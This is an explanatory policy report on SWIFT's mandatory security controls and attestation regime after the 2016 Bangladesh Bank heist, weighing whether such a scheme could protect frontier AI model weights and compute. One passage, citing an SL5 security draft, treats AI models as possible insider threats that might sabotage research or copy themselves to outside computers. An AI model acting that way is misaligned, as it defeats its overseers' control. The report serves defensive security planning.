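# Mandatory Security Controls and Self-Attestation in Industry Networks, and Whether They Could Secure Frontier AI Companies

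## Why networks regulate their members' security, and what AI companies have to protect

Many industries depend on shared networks in which a break-in at one organisation can cost the others money or endanger the public. In several of them, the body in charge requires every organisation on the network to meet a common list of security measures and to declare regularly whether it does. SWIFT, the messaging network that carries payment instructions between banks, has the fullest scheme of this kind. Payment card companies, defence contractors, electricity suppliers and the organisations behind internet routing have comparable schemes, with varying amounts of outside checking. The question is whether such a scheme could protect the leading AI companies' trained models and the computing power that trains and runs them.

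### The parts of a scheme

Suppose a bank called Harbour Bank sends payment instructions over a network. The **operator** runs the network and sets its security rules. Harbour is a **member** because it has joined the network and accepted those rules. Each security measure the operator requires or recommends is a **control**. Harbour must meet every mandatory control, which might include making employees use a hardware key as well as a password to log in to the payment system. The operator might also recommend that members hire outsiders once a year to try to break in, which is an advisory control that Harbour can decline.

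Every December, Harbour's head of security signs a form stating which controls the bank meets. If nobody else has checked the form, it is a **self-attestation**. If people who do not run the controls have tested them, the bank has had an **independent assessment**. These testers can work for an outside firm or for Harbour's own internal audit department.

Another bank that accepts payments from Harbour is Harbour's **counterparty**. If Harbour's security is weak, that bank could pay out on a forged instruction. The scheme has **counterparty visibility** if the operator lets the counterparty see Harbour's attestation and act on it, for example by asking questions or capping the payments it will accept.

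### Why a firm spends too little on security

Harbour will decide how much to spend on security based on what a break-in would cost it. It will ignore losses that fall on other banks, so it will tend to spend less than everyone affected would want. The gap widens when the victims are strangers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study of US security rules from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of chemical plants. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk site, and a plant's owner would bear only part of the cost of a disaster there.

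Connections between firms make the problem worse, because each firm then gets less safety from its own spending. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) shows this for airlines that transfer baggage to one another. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 had entered the baggage system through another airline, so Pan Am would not have caught it by screening only the bags it checked in itself.

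In their numerical example, two airlines each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. Screening costs 95. An airline that does not screen has a 10% chance of a bomb in one of its own bags, and there is a 20% chance that an unscreened bag from the other airline brings one aboard. An explosion costs 1,000, and an airline can suffer it only once. The expected cost to one airline then depends on what the other does:

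| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 95 | 295 |
| This airline does not screen | 100 | 280 |

If the other airline screens, screening is worth the money because it costs 95 and avoids an expected loss of 100. If the other does not, an airline that screens pays 95 and still faces an expected loss of 200 from transferred bags, for a total of 295, while not screening has an expected cost of 280. Both arrangements are stable because neither airline gains by changing its choice alone, even though each bears a cost of 95 when both screen and 280 when neither does. In the later journal version, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) add that the incentive to invest can in some settings fall towards zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

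The example shows the economic argument for counterparty visibility. An airline that is confident the other one screens has a reason to screen too, so a believable declaration can move both from not screening to screening. Kunreuther and Heal list industry associations, along with regulation and taxes, as ways to bring about this coordination. With these numbers, assurance makes a difference only when screening costs between 80 and 100. Below 80, each airline would screen regardless of what the other did. Above 100, neither would screen, however much it trusted the other, unless someone compelled the spending or paid for it.

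Some AI security measures probably go beyond what any single company could justify commercially. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, called for public investment in such measures. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI companies and would gain from this spending, as the paper discloses.

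### Five developers and one thief

Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current capability, are less tightly connected than airlines or banks. A thief inside one developer's network has no automatic route into another's. Their security is still interdependent, because if several developers hold models that could do similar harm, a thief needs to steal only one of those models.

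Suppose five developers hold equally dangerous models and each has a 10% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five avoid theft that year is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one theft. If four of them cut their risk to 2% and the fifth stays at 10%, the chance of at least one theft falls to 17%. If the fifth also cuts its risk to 2%, the chance falls to 9.6%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

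The laggard in this example accounts for 7.4 of the 17 percentage points, and improving its security would lower the total more after the other four have improved than before. A developer that improves alone, while the other four stay at 10%, lowers the total only from 41% to 36%. Each company therefore has more reason to tighten its security as its rivals tighten theirs, much as the airlines did.

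Real thefts would not be independent. An attacker who finds four developers well defended may turn to the fifth, and if that doubled the fifth company's risk to 20%, the chance of at least one theft would be 26% rather than 17%. If each company's risk stayed the same but came partly from a flaw in software that all five use, a year with any theft would be less likely, but losing several models at once would be more likely. Some models are also more dangerous than others, so a scheme might reasonably require more of the company with the most capable one.

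Mitch and colleagues doubt that developers will protect their models well enough without outside pressure. The companies are racing one another, security slows them down, and a developer that believes its peers are skimping has less reason to invest. The paper also sets out the reasonable argument that developers need no such pressure, because their models are expensive and earn their revenue, and several companies have the money, expertise and published commitments to protect them. It acknowledges that strict rules could shut out small firms and slow down domestic companies while foreign competitors carry on. Unlike nuclear power, AI also has little precedent for a security lapse at a private company causing large-scale harm. How much compulsion is justified depends heavily on how dangerous one expects a stolen model to be.

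### Weights and compute

A trained AI model consists largely of **model weights**, numbers adjusted during training until the model produces useful answers. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Weights are expensive to produce but take up little storage space. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, the weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model from 2026, take up 1.5 terabytes. They would fit on a portable drive.

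**Compute** means the chips and data centres that train and run models. It can't be copied like a file, so the main risk is misuse. An intruder might run their own work on a developer's machines, or a thief might rent capacity to run a stolen model. A weakness in a data centre can also expose a model's weights, because they sit in the memory of the chips while the model is running.

A thief who has the weights needs little else. RAND lists two further requirements: enough compute to run the model, which it estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. The thief could then remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, and the developer could not monitor or stop how the model was used. A company can close the accounts of customers who misuse its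 model, but it cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computers, and there is no way to find every duplicate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that when developers publish weights deliberately, websites can take down their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded the model keeps it.

Deliberate publication also limits what a scheme could achieve, because guarding a model's weights serves no purpose once its developer has released them. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best published ones. On that estimate, protecting a given set of weights only delays wider access to what the model can do, and the delay matters most when the model can do something dangerous that no published model can.

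Criminals could use a stolen model without safeguards for fraud or hacking, a rival firm could save itself years of research, and a disgruntled employee could sell what they already have access to. States have the strongest motives. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues point to models able to automate AI research, which governments would want either to acquire or to deny to their rivals. They also treat AI models as a possible insider threat, since a misaligned model might sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside computers. DiMolfetta reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) that former US officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

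The public record of actual theft is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, although RAND had earlier counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked beyond recall. Two incidents from 2026 come close without being thefts of weights:

- In April an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The weak link was outside the developer.
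- In September US agencies said that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, as described in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which yields an imitation and leaves the original weights where they were.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

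People usually discuss how well a developer protects its weights in terms taken from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, tampered equipment from a supplier, reading a computer's stray electromagnetic signals, armed break-ins, and distillation. The experts judged how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They judged that eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for any attacker less capable than a state's hacking operations.

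RAND then defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker. It assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method that the measure blocks. Each level also includes the measures from all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers a developer can probably withstand | Examples from RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs |
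| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, compulsory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
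| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

A developer at SL5 could plausibly say that it would stop most such operations, which is a weaker claim than saying it "probably" would. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an attack to 1,000 experts working for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The limit on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of model weights. Over a connection carrying one gigabit per second, 1.5 terabytes would leave a building in a little over three hours. At one megabit per second it would take more than four months, giving defenders far longer to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs for hidden data, which would also slow a covert theft, from minutes or hours to days or years. RAND's experts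 disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

That dispute was typical of the higher levels. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed over details at SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop anyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. An operator writing mandatory controls for AI companies would therefore find it easiest to get expert agreement on controls against the least dangerous attackers.

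It would also have to turn the levels into rules, because RAND offered its benchmarks as guidance and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker a developer can keep out, and a company could meet most of a benchmark and still fail to keep that attacker out. Strong passwords don't stop a bribed employee, and protecting most copies of the weights doesn't help if a forgotten copy sits on a poorly defended server. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, predicts that AI models will make less well-resourced attackers more capable, so measures that were enough for a given level in 2024 may not stay enough.

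In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It has started with the items that take longest, such as secure buildings and chips with the necessary protections built in.

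## SWIFT: the controls, the yearly attestation and who can see it

For most of its history, SWIFT concentrated on the network that connects its members and left them to secure their own computers. In February 2016, thieves took over the payment systems of one member, Bangladesh Bank, and used them to send orders that looked genuine. In response, SWIFT made a common list of controls compulsory and required every member to attest to them each year.

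### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. To pay someone from that account, it sent the New York Fed an instruction over SWIFT. The thieves therefore needed access to the bank's SWIFT terminals and login details that would pass as its staff's.

According to the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged*, they got into the bank's network with spear-phishing emails, which are designed to trick particular people into letting an attacker in, and from there they reached the terminals connected to SWIFT. A news article republished by Vulners, a security database, adds that a poorly configured network switch had undermined the bank's firewall and made it easier to steal the login details.

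Over a weekend in early February, the thieves sent the New York Fed about three dozen requests to move money from Bangladesh Bank's account to accounts in the Philippines and Sri Lanka, according to the US criminal complaint quoted in PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*. The requests totaled $951 million, according to QA Financial's *SWIFT announces plan to bolster banks' cyber security*. The New York Fed carried out four that sent money to the Philippines, and the thieves got away with $81 million. Bangladesh Bank gave a figure of $101 million when it sued the Philippine bank that had received the transfers, as Willkie's *National bank of Bangladesh sues to recover funds* (2019) reports. The extra $20 million probably reflects money sent to Sri Lanka.

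To keep the bank's staff from noticing, the thieves also installed malware that interfered with the bank's confirmations and database records of its SWIFT messages, then used other malware to delete the evidence. They disabled the printer that logged each transaction, according to FF News, and tampered with the PDF reader that staff used to check statements, according to American Banker's *Banks with lax security could get kicked off Swift, its CEO says*.

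SWIFT's network was responsible for delivering each message intact and confirming which member had sent it, and the fraudulent messages did come from Bangladesh Bank's terminals. SWIFT's chief executive, Gottfried Leibbrandt, could therefore truthfully say that the thieves had not compromised the network, its software or its core messaging services. But a bank receiving an instruction also needed to know that someone with authority had ordered the payment, which SWIFT could not confirm.

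Bangladesh Bank was not the only victim. In May 2016 Leibbrandt knew of at least two other cases, and by June investigators had reportedly found breaches at as many as 12 other banks. Slides from April 2017 by SWIFT's Trepanier describe a common pattern in which attackers break into a member's systems, obtain an operator's valid login details, send fraudulent messages and hide the evidence. US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the Bangladesh theft and other attacks. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026) reported that in Bangladesh's own criminal case, the deadline for the investigators' report was postponed for the hundredth time in November 2026.

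### How a cooperative came to set rules for its owners

SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law, owned by some of its users. More than 11,000 organisations in over 200 countries use the network. Over 2,000 of them hold shares, roughly in proportion to what they pay for messaging, and none holds more than 5%, according to SWIFT's (2024) guide for its customers' purchasing departments. Only banks, securities dealers and investment managers can become shareholders, so many users must follow SWIFT's rules without owning shares. The shareholders appoint its 25 directors.

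No government had given SWIFT authority over its members' security. The central banks of the G-10 group of large economies have overseen SWIFT since 1998 because so many payment systems depend on it, but central banks do not regulate it as a payment system. Announcing the new programme in a speech published by SWIFT (2016), Leibbrandt said "we are not a regulator, and we are not a policeman". He said SWIFT could not secure its customers' systems or take responsibility for them.

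SWIFT had a contract with every member. An organisation that joins signs an undertaking to follow SWIFT's by-laws, Corporate Rules and general terms, and SWIFT offers almost everyone the same terms. It could therefore place a new duty on thousands of organisations in many countries without waiting for each country to pass a law.

The owners also had a reason to want this. Leibbrandt argued that a bank could go out of business if it lost control of its payment systems, whereas a retailer usually survives losing customers' card details. He said SWIFT was responding as its "owners and overseers" expected. His plan, announced on 24 May 2016, covered five areas: sharing information about attacks, tightening the security requirements for software that members run themselves, writing guidelines and audit frameworks, spotting unusual payments, and certifying outside suppliers.

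SWIFT introduced the mandatory controls in April 2017 and the policy on attesting to them a month later. Members help to write each new version of the controls. For the 2021 version, SWIFT consulted about 150 outside stakeholders and received around 30 written responses, 13 of them from the national groups that represent its members, according to SWIFT's *CSP Update 2021* (2020), a set of webinar slides. SWIFT can publish a version only if its board approves it and the central banks don't object. Consulting the banks that will have to pay for a control probably makes the rules easier to accept, though it also gives members a chance to weaken or delay them.

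### What the framework requires

SWIFT calls the scheme the Customer Security Programme and its list of controls the Customer Security Controls Framework. The framework has three objectives, which SWIFT divides into seven principles. Each control's number begins with the number of its principle.

| Objective | Principle | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Secure your environment | 1. Restrict internet access and separate critical systems from the general office network | 1.1 Protecting the SWIFT environment |
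| | 2. Reduce the number of weaknesses an attacker could use | 2.7 Vulnerability scanning |
| | 3. Physically secure the environment | 3.1 Physical security |
| Know and limit access | 4. Prevent theft of login details | 4.2 Multi-factor login |
| | 5. Manage identities and divide up privileges | 5.1 Limits on who can access what |
| Detect and respond | 6. Detect unusual activity | 6.4 Logging and monitoring |
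| | 7. Plan for incidents and share information | 7.1 Incident response planning |

Which controls apply to a member depends on how much SWIFT-related equipment it runs. SWIFT sorts members into five architecture types:

- **A1 and A2** run their own interface software for SWIFT messages.
- **A3** members use a smaller connector, made by SWIFT or a compatible vendor, to reach a service provider that runs the interface.
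- **A4** members use a connector of their own, such as a general file-transfer server.
- **B** members have no such connection and enter payments by hand on a screen.

In the 2021 version, a type A1 member had to meet 22 mandatory controls and a type B member 14. Outsourcing can reduce the number that apply, but the member must still check that its supplier complies.

The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework 2025* (2026) lists Control 1.1, which requires a member to keep its SWIFT systems in a secure zone, separate from the rest of its network. An employee who opened a phishing email would still expose the office computers, but the intruder would have to get through another barrier to reach the payment terminals, as the Bangladesh thieves did.

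**Control 4.2** requires multi-factor login, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. Schellman's *SWIFT Reinforcing the Security of the Global Banking System* says the second factor can be a USB token, a smartcard or a one-time code on a phone. Multi-factor login helps less against an intruder who waits for an employee to log in and then takes over the open session, so other controls cover the session, the integrity of the software and the logs.

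**Control 2.9** is meant to keep members' outgoing transactions within the bounds of their normal business, for example by blocking or querying orders sent outside working hours. A rule like that could have caught three dozen weekend requests even though the thieves had valid login details. SWIFT nevertheless kept the control advisory until the 2022 version.

Members can meet each control using SWIFT's suggested method or another that achieves the control's stated objective, deals with the same risks and covers the same equipment. SWIFT tells assessors to treat both routes as equally valid and not to use its guidelines as a strict checklist. That flexibility makes one list of controls workable for both a global bank and a small broker, but two members can report that they meet the same control while having quite different protection.

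The framework also covers only part of a bank. It usually applies to the secure zone, the infrastructure beneath it and the servers that pass messages in and out, according to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*. The systems in which staff prepare payments before passing them to SWIFT are usually outside its scope, so a bank could meet every mandatory control and still have poor security elsewhere.

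### How advisory controls become mandatory

SWIFT usually introduces a new requirement as advisory, which gives members at least two yearly cycles to plan and pay for it before it can become mandatory. It publishes each version of the framework in July, a year before members begin attesting to it. The 2026 version came out on 1 July 2025, and members can attest to it between 1 July and 31 December 2026, which gives them up to 18 months to comply. SWIFT can issue an emergency version in response to an urgent threat but says in *Understand Controls* that it rarely does.

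The first version of SWIFT's framework had 16 mandatory and 11 advisory controls, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *SWIFT publishes mandatory controls for customers* (2017). The 2026 version has 26 mandatory and six advisory controls, according to Deloitte's *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment*.

| Version | Mandatory | Advisory | Total |
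|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| 2019 | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| 2021 | 22 | 9 | 31 |
| 2022 | 23 | 9 | 32 |
| 2024 | 25 | 7 | 32 |
| 2026 | 26 | 6 | 32 |

The full list grew by five controls while the mandatory part grew by ten, because SWIFT repeatedly made advisory controls mandatory. In 2020, SWIFT let members attest to the 2019 version again because of the pandemic.

These counts are only a rough guide to how much more SWIFT demands. Some new controls came from splitting an old one in two. For example, the rule on restricting internet access became a separate mandatory control in 2021, but it had been part of control 1.1 since the first version, so members who already complied had nothing new to do. SWIFT can also demand more without adding a control. In 2026 it made protection mandatory for the small programs some members use to send payments automatically. Many members that had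 attested as type B now count as type A4 and must meet more controls.

Control 2.4 shows how long SWIFT can take to make a recommended control mandatory. It protects payment data travelling between a member's SWIFT systems and the first back-office systems they connect to, where an attacker might alter a payment before it reaches the secure zone. SWIFT recommended this protection in 2017 and made it mandatory in 2026, but only for new connections. It expects to include older ones in the 2028 version. A member could therefore leave an old connection unprotected for 11 years after the first recommendation and still comply with every mandatory control.

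Small banks and firms with old systems need time to make such changes, and a rule that thousands of members could not meet would be of little use. The schedule suits threats that change slowly. BDO reports that SWIFT has responded to AI systems' recent improvement at hacking by pressing members to apply the existing controls more urgently, but has not added any controls specific to AI.

### The yearly attestation

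Members submit their attestations through an online application called KYC Security Attestation. KYC stands for "know your customer", the banking term for checking who one is dealing with. For each control, the member states whether it complies and, if not, gives a date by which it will. One employee drafts the attestation and another approves it.

A new member must attest before it can start using the network. Existing members attest again between July and December each year, and an attestation submitted in that window stays valid until the end of the following year. If it expires, the application marks it amber. A member that fails a mandatory control must still attest and report the failure. In the programme's first years members only had to attest for themselves, but since 2021 SWIFT has required an independent assessment to support each attestation.

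When SWIFT launched the scheme, it set a later deadline for meeting the controls than for attesting to them. Members had to submit their first attestation by the end of 2017, whatever it showed, and had until the end of 2018 to meet all the mandatory controls. A bank could therefore admit to gaps in its first attestation and still have time to close them.

### Who can see an attestation

The policy SWIFT published in May 2017 let members choose whether to share their attestations. Its announcement, *Enhancing security; increasing transparency* (2017), promised access to the attestations of "consenting counterparties", and a later notice, *Updates to the Policy provide further clarity and additional information*, said that members could share their data at their own discretion. An early press report, PaymentsJournal's *SWIFT to Name and Shame Banks Who Fail to Meet Security Standards*, had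 suggested broader disclosure, saying that members' compliance status would be available to their counterparties from January 2018.

If a counterparty of Harbour Bank wants to know whether Harbour meets the controls, one of the counterparty's employees with the "requester" role sends Harbour a request through the application. A Harbour employee with the "granter" role approves or refuses it. If Harbour approves, the counterparty can see which controls Harbour meets, which it does not, and when it expects to meet the rest. A large bank can send up to 250 requests at once and download a combined report on every member that has given it access (Dazard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021, *SWIFT Customer Security Programme*). Harbour can also list banks whose requests the application approves automatically.

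Asking for consent made sense because a list of unmet controls shows an attacker where a bank is weak, and the list is more likely to leak when more people hold it. SWIFT's general terms also require it to keep information it exchanges with customers confidential. Deloitte notes that counterparties without permission can still see whether a member has an attestation and whether it has published it, but not the details.

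But many requests went unanswered. Harbour might not reply because it had something to hide, because its policies forbade sharing or because nobody had checked the inbox, and its counterparty could not tell which. The counterparty therefore gained no new reason to spend on its own security, like an airline that is unsure how well another airline screens baggage.

In November 2020 SWIFT activated a feature called "Grant All", which approves every pending and future access request from banks that a member exchanges messages with. Members had two months' notice to opt out. SWIFT enrolled everyone who did nothing, although they could still leave later. SWIFT's October 2021 ebook for banks, *Unlocking the value of your counterparties' CSP attestation data*, describes the feature as applying to members that had "opted in" and does not mention that SWIFT had enrolled members by default.

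Grant All kept the principle of consent but removed most of the effort of giving it. According to the ebook, it largely solved the problem of unanswered requests. Dazard and colleagues report that requests rose by more than 45% in 2021, and that 28% came from members that had not sent one before. They do not give the number of requests, so the growth could have started from a small base.

### What banks did with the information

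Six banks described their practice in SWIFT's ebook. SWIFT chose them as early adopters and used them to encourage others, so they were probably more diligent than most members.

Lloyds Bank had the strictest rule. It refused new counterparties that missed any mandatory control, and it told applicants so. For existing counterparties, it looked for other reassurance and asked how they planned to close the gaps. The bank had also struggled to decide which department should do the checks, because no regulation required them. They came too early to fit its usual vetting of new customers, and its rules on financial crime were too specific to cover them. Lloyds eventually added the checks to its payment services policy and hired a contractor to design the process, which ran on a spreadsheet and a slide deck.

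Deutsche Bank asked any counterparty that missed a control what had happened. Some failures were trivial, such as an attestation that the counterparty had saved as a draft but never submitted. Leif Simon, a director at Deutsche Bank, said the bank intended to keep doing business with its counterparties and wanted to avoid having to "pull the plug".

Bank of America gave the most weight to a handful of controls it considered critical. It added attestation data to its yearly reviews of high-risk clients. If a client wanted to expand its business but refused to share its attestation, the bank counted the refusal against the client.

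Standard Bank, which is based in South Africa, pointed out that a bank can't always be selective, because some countries may have only one suitable partner. The practical option there is to help that partner improve. Standard Bank also saw a use for attestations after an attack, when it could compare what a counterparty had declared with what had gone wrong.

None of the six described ending an existing relationship because of an attestation. The threat of lost business was therefore strongest for a bank seeking new partners, and weakest for one that already had them or was hard to replace. Each bank also made its own decision, so Harbour might lose Lloyds as a prospective partner over a missed control but keep all its existing counterparties.

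### Sanctions and disconnection

SWIFT treats a member as in breach of the policy if it has no valid attestation, does not meet all the mandatory controls, connects through a non-compliant service provider or fails to complete an external assessment that SWIFT has ordered. The main sanction, described in *Attest to increase community transparency*, is that SWIFT may report the member to its local supervisor, such as the Federal Reserve Board in the United States. Some members, including many ordinary companies, have no financial supervisor, and SWIFT may report them to the counterparties they exchange messages with.

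A supervisor can order a bank to fix its systems and SWIFT cannot, so reporting a bank to its supervisor can have more effect than anything SWIFT could do itself. The effect depends on how the supervisor responds, and SWIFT reserves the right to report members but doesn't promise to report every one. An AI scheme that copied this sanction would need a public authority with comparable powers over developers.

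SWIFT can also order a member to pay for an external assessment. According to Deloitte, SWIFT selects some members at random each year and is more likely to choose those it considers at high risk, including any that have attested that they lack a control. If a member refuses, SWIFT may report it to its supervisor.

In June 2016 Leibbrandt said SWIFT could take the harsher step of telling members with poor security that "we could cut you off", in an interview quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Swift Could Ban Banks with Weak Security*. The advantage, he said, would be a clear minimum standard for everyone on the network. He told another interviewer that he knew of no member SWIFT had ever removed for lax security. American Banker noted that a disconnected bank might have little incentive to improve its security while it could still do business with other banks outside SWIFT.

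SWIFT's published descriptions of its policy do not list disconnection as a consequence of missing a control. BDO, which carries out more than 100 SWIFT assessments a year, tells its clients that a member that attests to non-compliance will not lose access to the network. Failing to submit an attestation is more serious because it breaches the member's contract with SWIFT. The Corporate Rules allow SWIFT to suspend or end membership in some circumstances, and the member can lose SWIFT's services as a result. SWIFT may therefore have grounds to remove a member that persistently refuses to attest, but it has not said publicly that it would.

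SWIFT does disconnect banks when the law requires it. In March 2022 the European Union prohibited messaging providers from serving certain Russian banks, and SWIFT (2022) told its customers that, as a Belgian company, it had to comply and would disconnect those banks on 12 March.

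## SWIFT: what the programme achieved and why self-attestation was no longer enough

By the first deadline, 31 December 2017, 89% of SWIFT's members had attested to how far they met the mandatory controls. SWIFT announced that those members sent over 99% of the messages on the network. The share of members attesting has stayed close to 90% in most years since. SWIFT nevertheless decided that self-attestation was not enough, and in 2021 it began requiring someone independent to check each attestation.

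### Attesting, complying and being secure

The 89% is the share of members that submitted a form, whatever they wrote on it. In 2017 a member could declare that it met none of the controls and still be counted. Even now, if Harbour Bank attests that it lacks multi-factor login, it breaches SWIFT's policy but still counts as having attested.

The share of members that declare they meet every mandatory control is more useful. The National Bank of Belgium, which leads the central banks' oversight of SWIFT, has published it for two years. Its *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2023) reports that 87% of members had a valid attestation at the end of 2022 and that 79% of those declared full compliance, which works out at 69% of all members.

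| Year | Members with a valid attestation | Attesters declaring full compliance | Attesters with an independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 89% | Not yet required | Not required |
| 2020 | 89% | – | Not required |
| 2021 | 89% | – | Over 94% |
| 2022 | 87% | 79% | 96% |
| 2023 | 86% | 84% | 93% |
| 2024 | 94% | – | 91% |

The 2023 figures come from the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024), which does not make clear whether the 84% declaring full compliance is a share of attesters or of all members. A share of attesters seems likelier, because the bank also says that compliance was in line with the two previous years, whereas a share of all members would mean that nearly every attester claimed full compliance. If it is a share of attesters, 72% of all members declared full compliance, and about 3,300 of SWIFT's 11,800 users either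 had no valid attestation or had admitted to a gap. The 2024 figures are from SWIFT's *Annual review 2024*, which does not give the share declaring full compliance.

SWIFT has also published compliance rates for individual controls, which look better. In 2020 they ranged from 93% to 99% across the mandatory controls, according to SWIFT's ebook for banks. A SWIFT slide gives an average of 97% in January 2021, up from 77% in an earlier count, when the lowest rate for any control was 52%. If members answered honestly, that is a large improvement.

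A high average compliance rate can still leave many members with a gap. Suppose all 19 mandatory controls of the time applied to every member, and each member that fell short missed only one. An average failure rate of 3% per control would then leave 57% of members (19 times 3%) with a gap. If the same few members accounted for most of the failures, the share could be as low as 7%, the failure rate for the control members missed most often. An intruder may need only one gap, so an operator that wants to know how exposed its members are should count those that meet every control.

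Full compliance is still only a member's own declaration about the systems around its SWIFT connection. Judging whether members became harder to rob requires looking at the attacks.

### How the attacks changed

SWIFT's *Three years on from Bangladesh* (2019) describes the attacks that SWIFT investigated in 2018 and early 2019. At the start of 2018, SWIFT began working more closely with anti-virus companies and firms that investigate break-ins. SWIFT says this quickly helped identify banks that criminals were targeting, in most cases before the criminals had sent any fraudulent payments. Typically the intruders had taken over employees' computers but had not yet reached the payment systems.

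Control 1.1, which separates the payment systems from the office network, should delay an intruder at that point. The report does not say whether the separation stopped these intruders or whether the anti-virus companies found them early. The intruders often spent weeks or months studying a bank before they tried to steal anything, which left time to catch them. Other banks along the payment chain stopped many of the payment instructions that the intruders did send.

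The thieves also requested smaller payments. The requests sent from Bangladesh Bank averaged about $27 million each, and until early 2018 fraudulent payments were typically for $10 million or more. After that, the average fell to between $0.25 million and $2 million. In the most recent cases, the attackers sent around ten payments within two hours, so a typical attempt would total between $2.5 million and $20 million.

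According to SWIFT, attackers were presumably making smaller payments to avoid detection. The smaller payments are therefore evidence that banks had become better at noticing large, unusual transfers, but not that the mandatory controls were keeping intruders out.

Attackers also changed their timing. The Bangladesh thieves struck just before a run of non-working days, which delayed detection. Some later attackers sent payments during working hours to blend in with ordinary traffic, and withdrew the money within hours. A rule that flags payments sent outside working hours would have missed these payments.

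Other checks would have caught most of these payments. The vast majority used a combination of sending, receiving and final bank that the victim had not used in the previous two years. The attackers also usually typed the payments directly into the SWIFT interface, so the bank's own accounting system had no matching record. A bank that compared its books with the next statement from the bank holding its money abroad would have seen payments it had never ordered.

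### Small banks and the 99% figure

Every bank targeted in the attacks SWIFT investigated made relatively few cross-border transactions per day. Most were in countries rated high or very high risk on the Basel AML Index, a ranking of money-laundering risk. The share of traffic covered by attestations is therefore a poor guide to how well the scheme covers likely victims.

The members that failed to attest in 2017 sent less than 1% of SWIFT's messages. The network carried an average of 28.14 million messages a day that year, according to Euromoney's *Swift customers step up to standards*, so those members could have been sending as many as 280,000 a day, while a typical theft took about ten.

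We cannot conclude that most of the victims were members that had not attested. Even if every non-attester in 2017 was in the half of members that were smallest, 78% of that half had attested. Some non-attesters may also have been of no use to a thief. SWIFT has identified over 1,100 users that only receive messages, such as companies that view their bank balances on a dashboard.

SWIFT's threat report does not compare the rate of attacks on members that had attested with the rate on those that had not, which would settle the question. The 99% figure does show that the large banks took part, which is important because so many others depend on them.

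### Other explanations for the improvement

The best evidence in the programme's favour is that reports of fraudulent messages stopped. SWIFT told its overseers that nobody had sent a fraudulent message over the network in 2021 or 2022, the first such years since the programme began. The National Bank of Belgium said in its 2024 report that members had reported no such incident since the start of 2021. The count relies on members reporting their losses, which an embarrassed bank might not do, but a sizeable theft is hard to hide from the other banks that handled the money.

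Losses had apparently been falling before that. Brett Lancaster, then head of the programme, said in a statement published by SWIFT that attackers tried to steal a third as much money in 2020 as in 2016, and that the vast majority of it was now being recovered. The drop looks larger because 2016 was the year of the Bangladesh theft. If the 2016 total includes the full $951 million those thieves requested, attackers still tried to steal more than $300 million in 2020.

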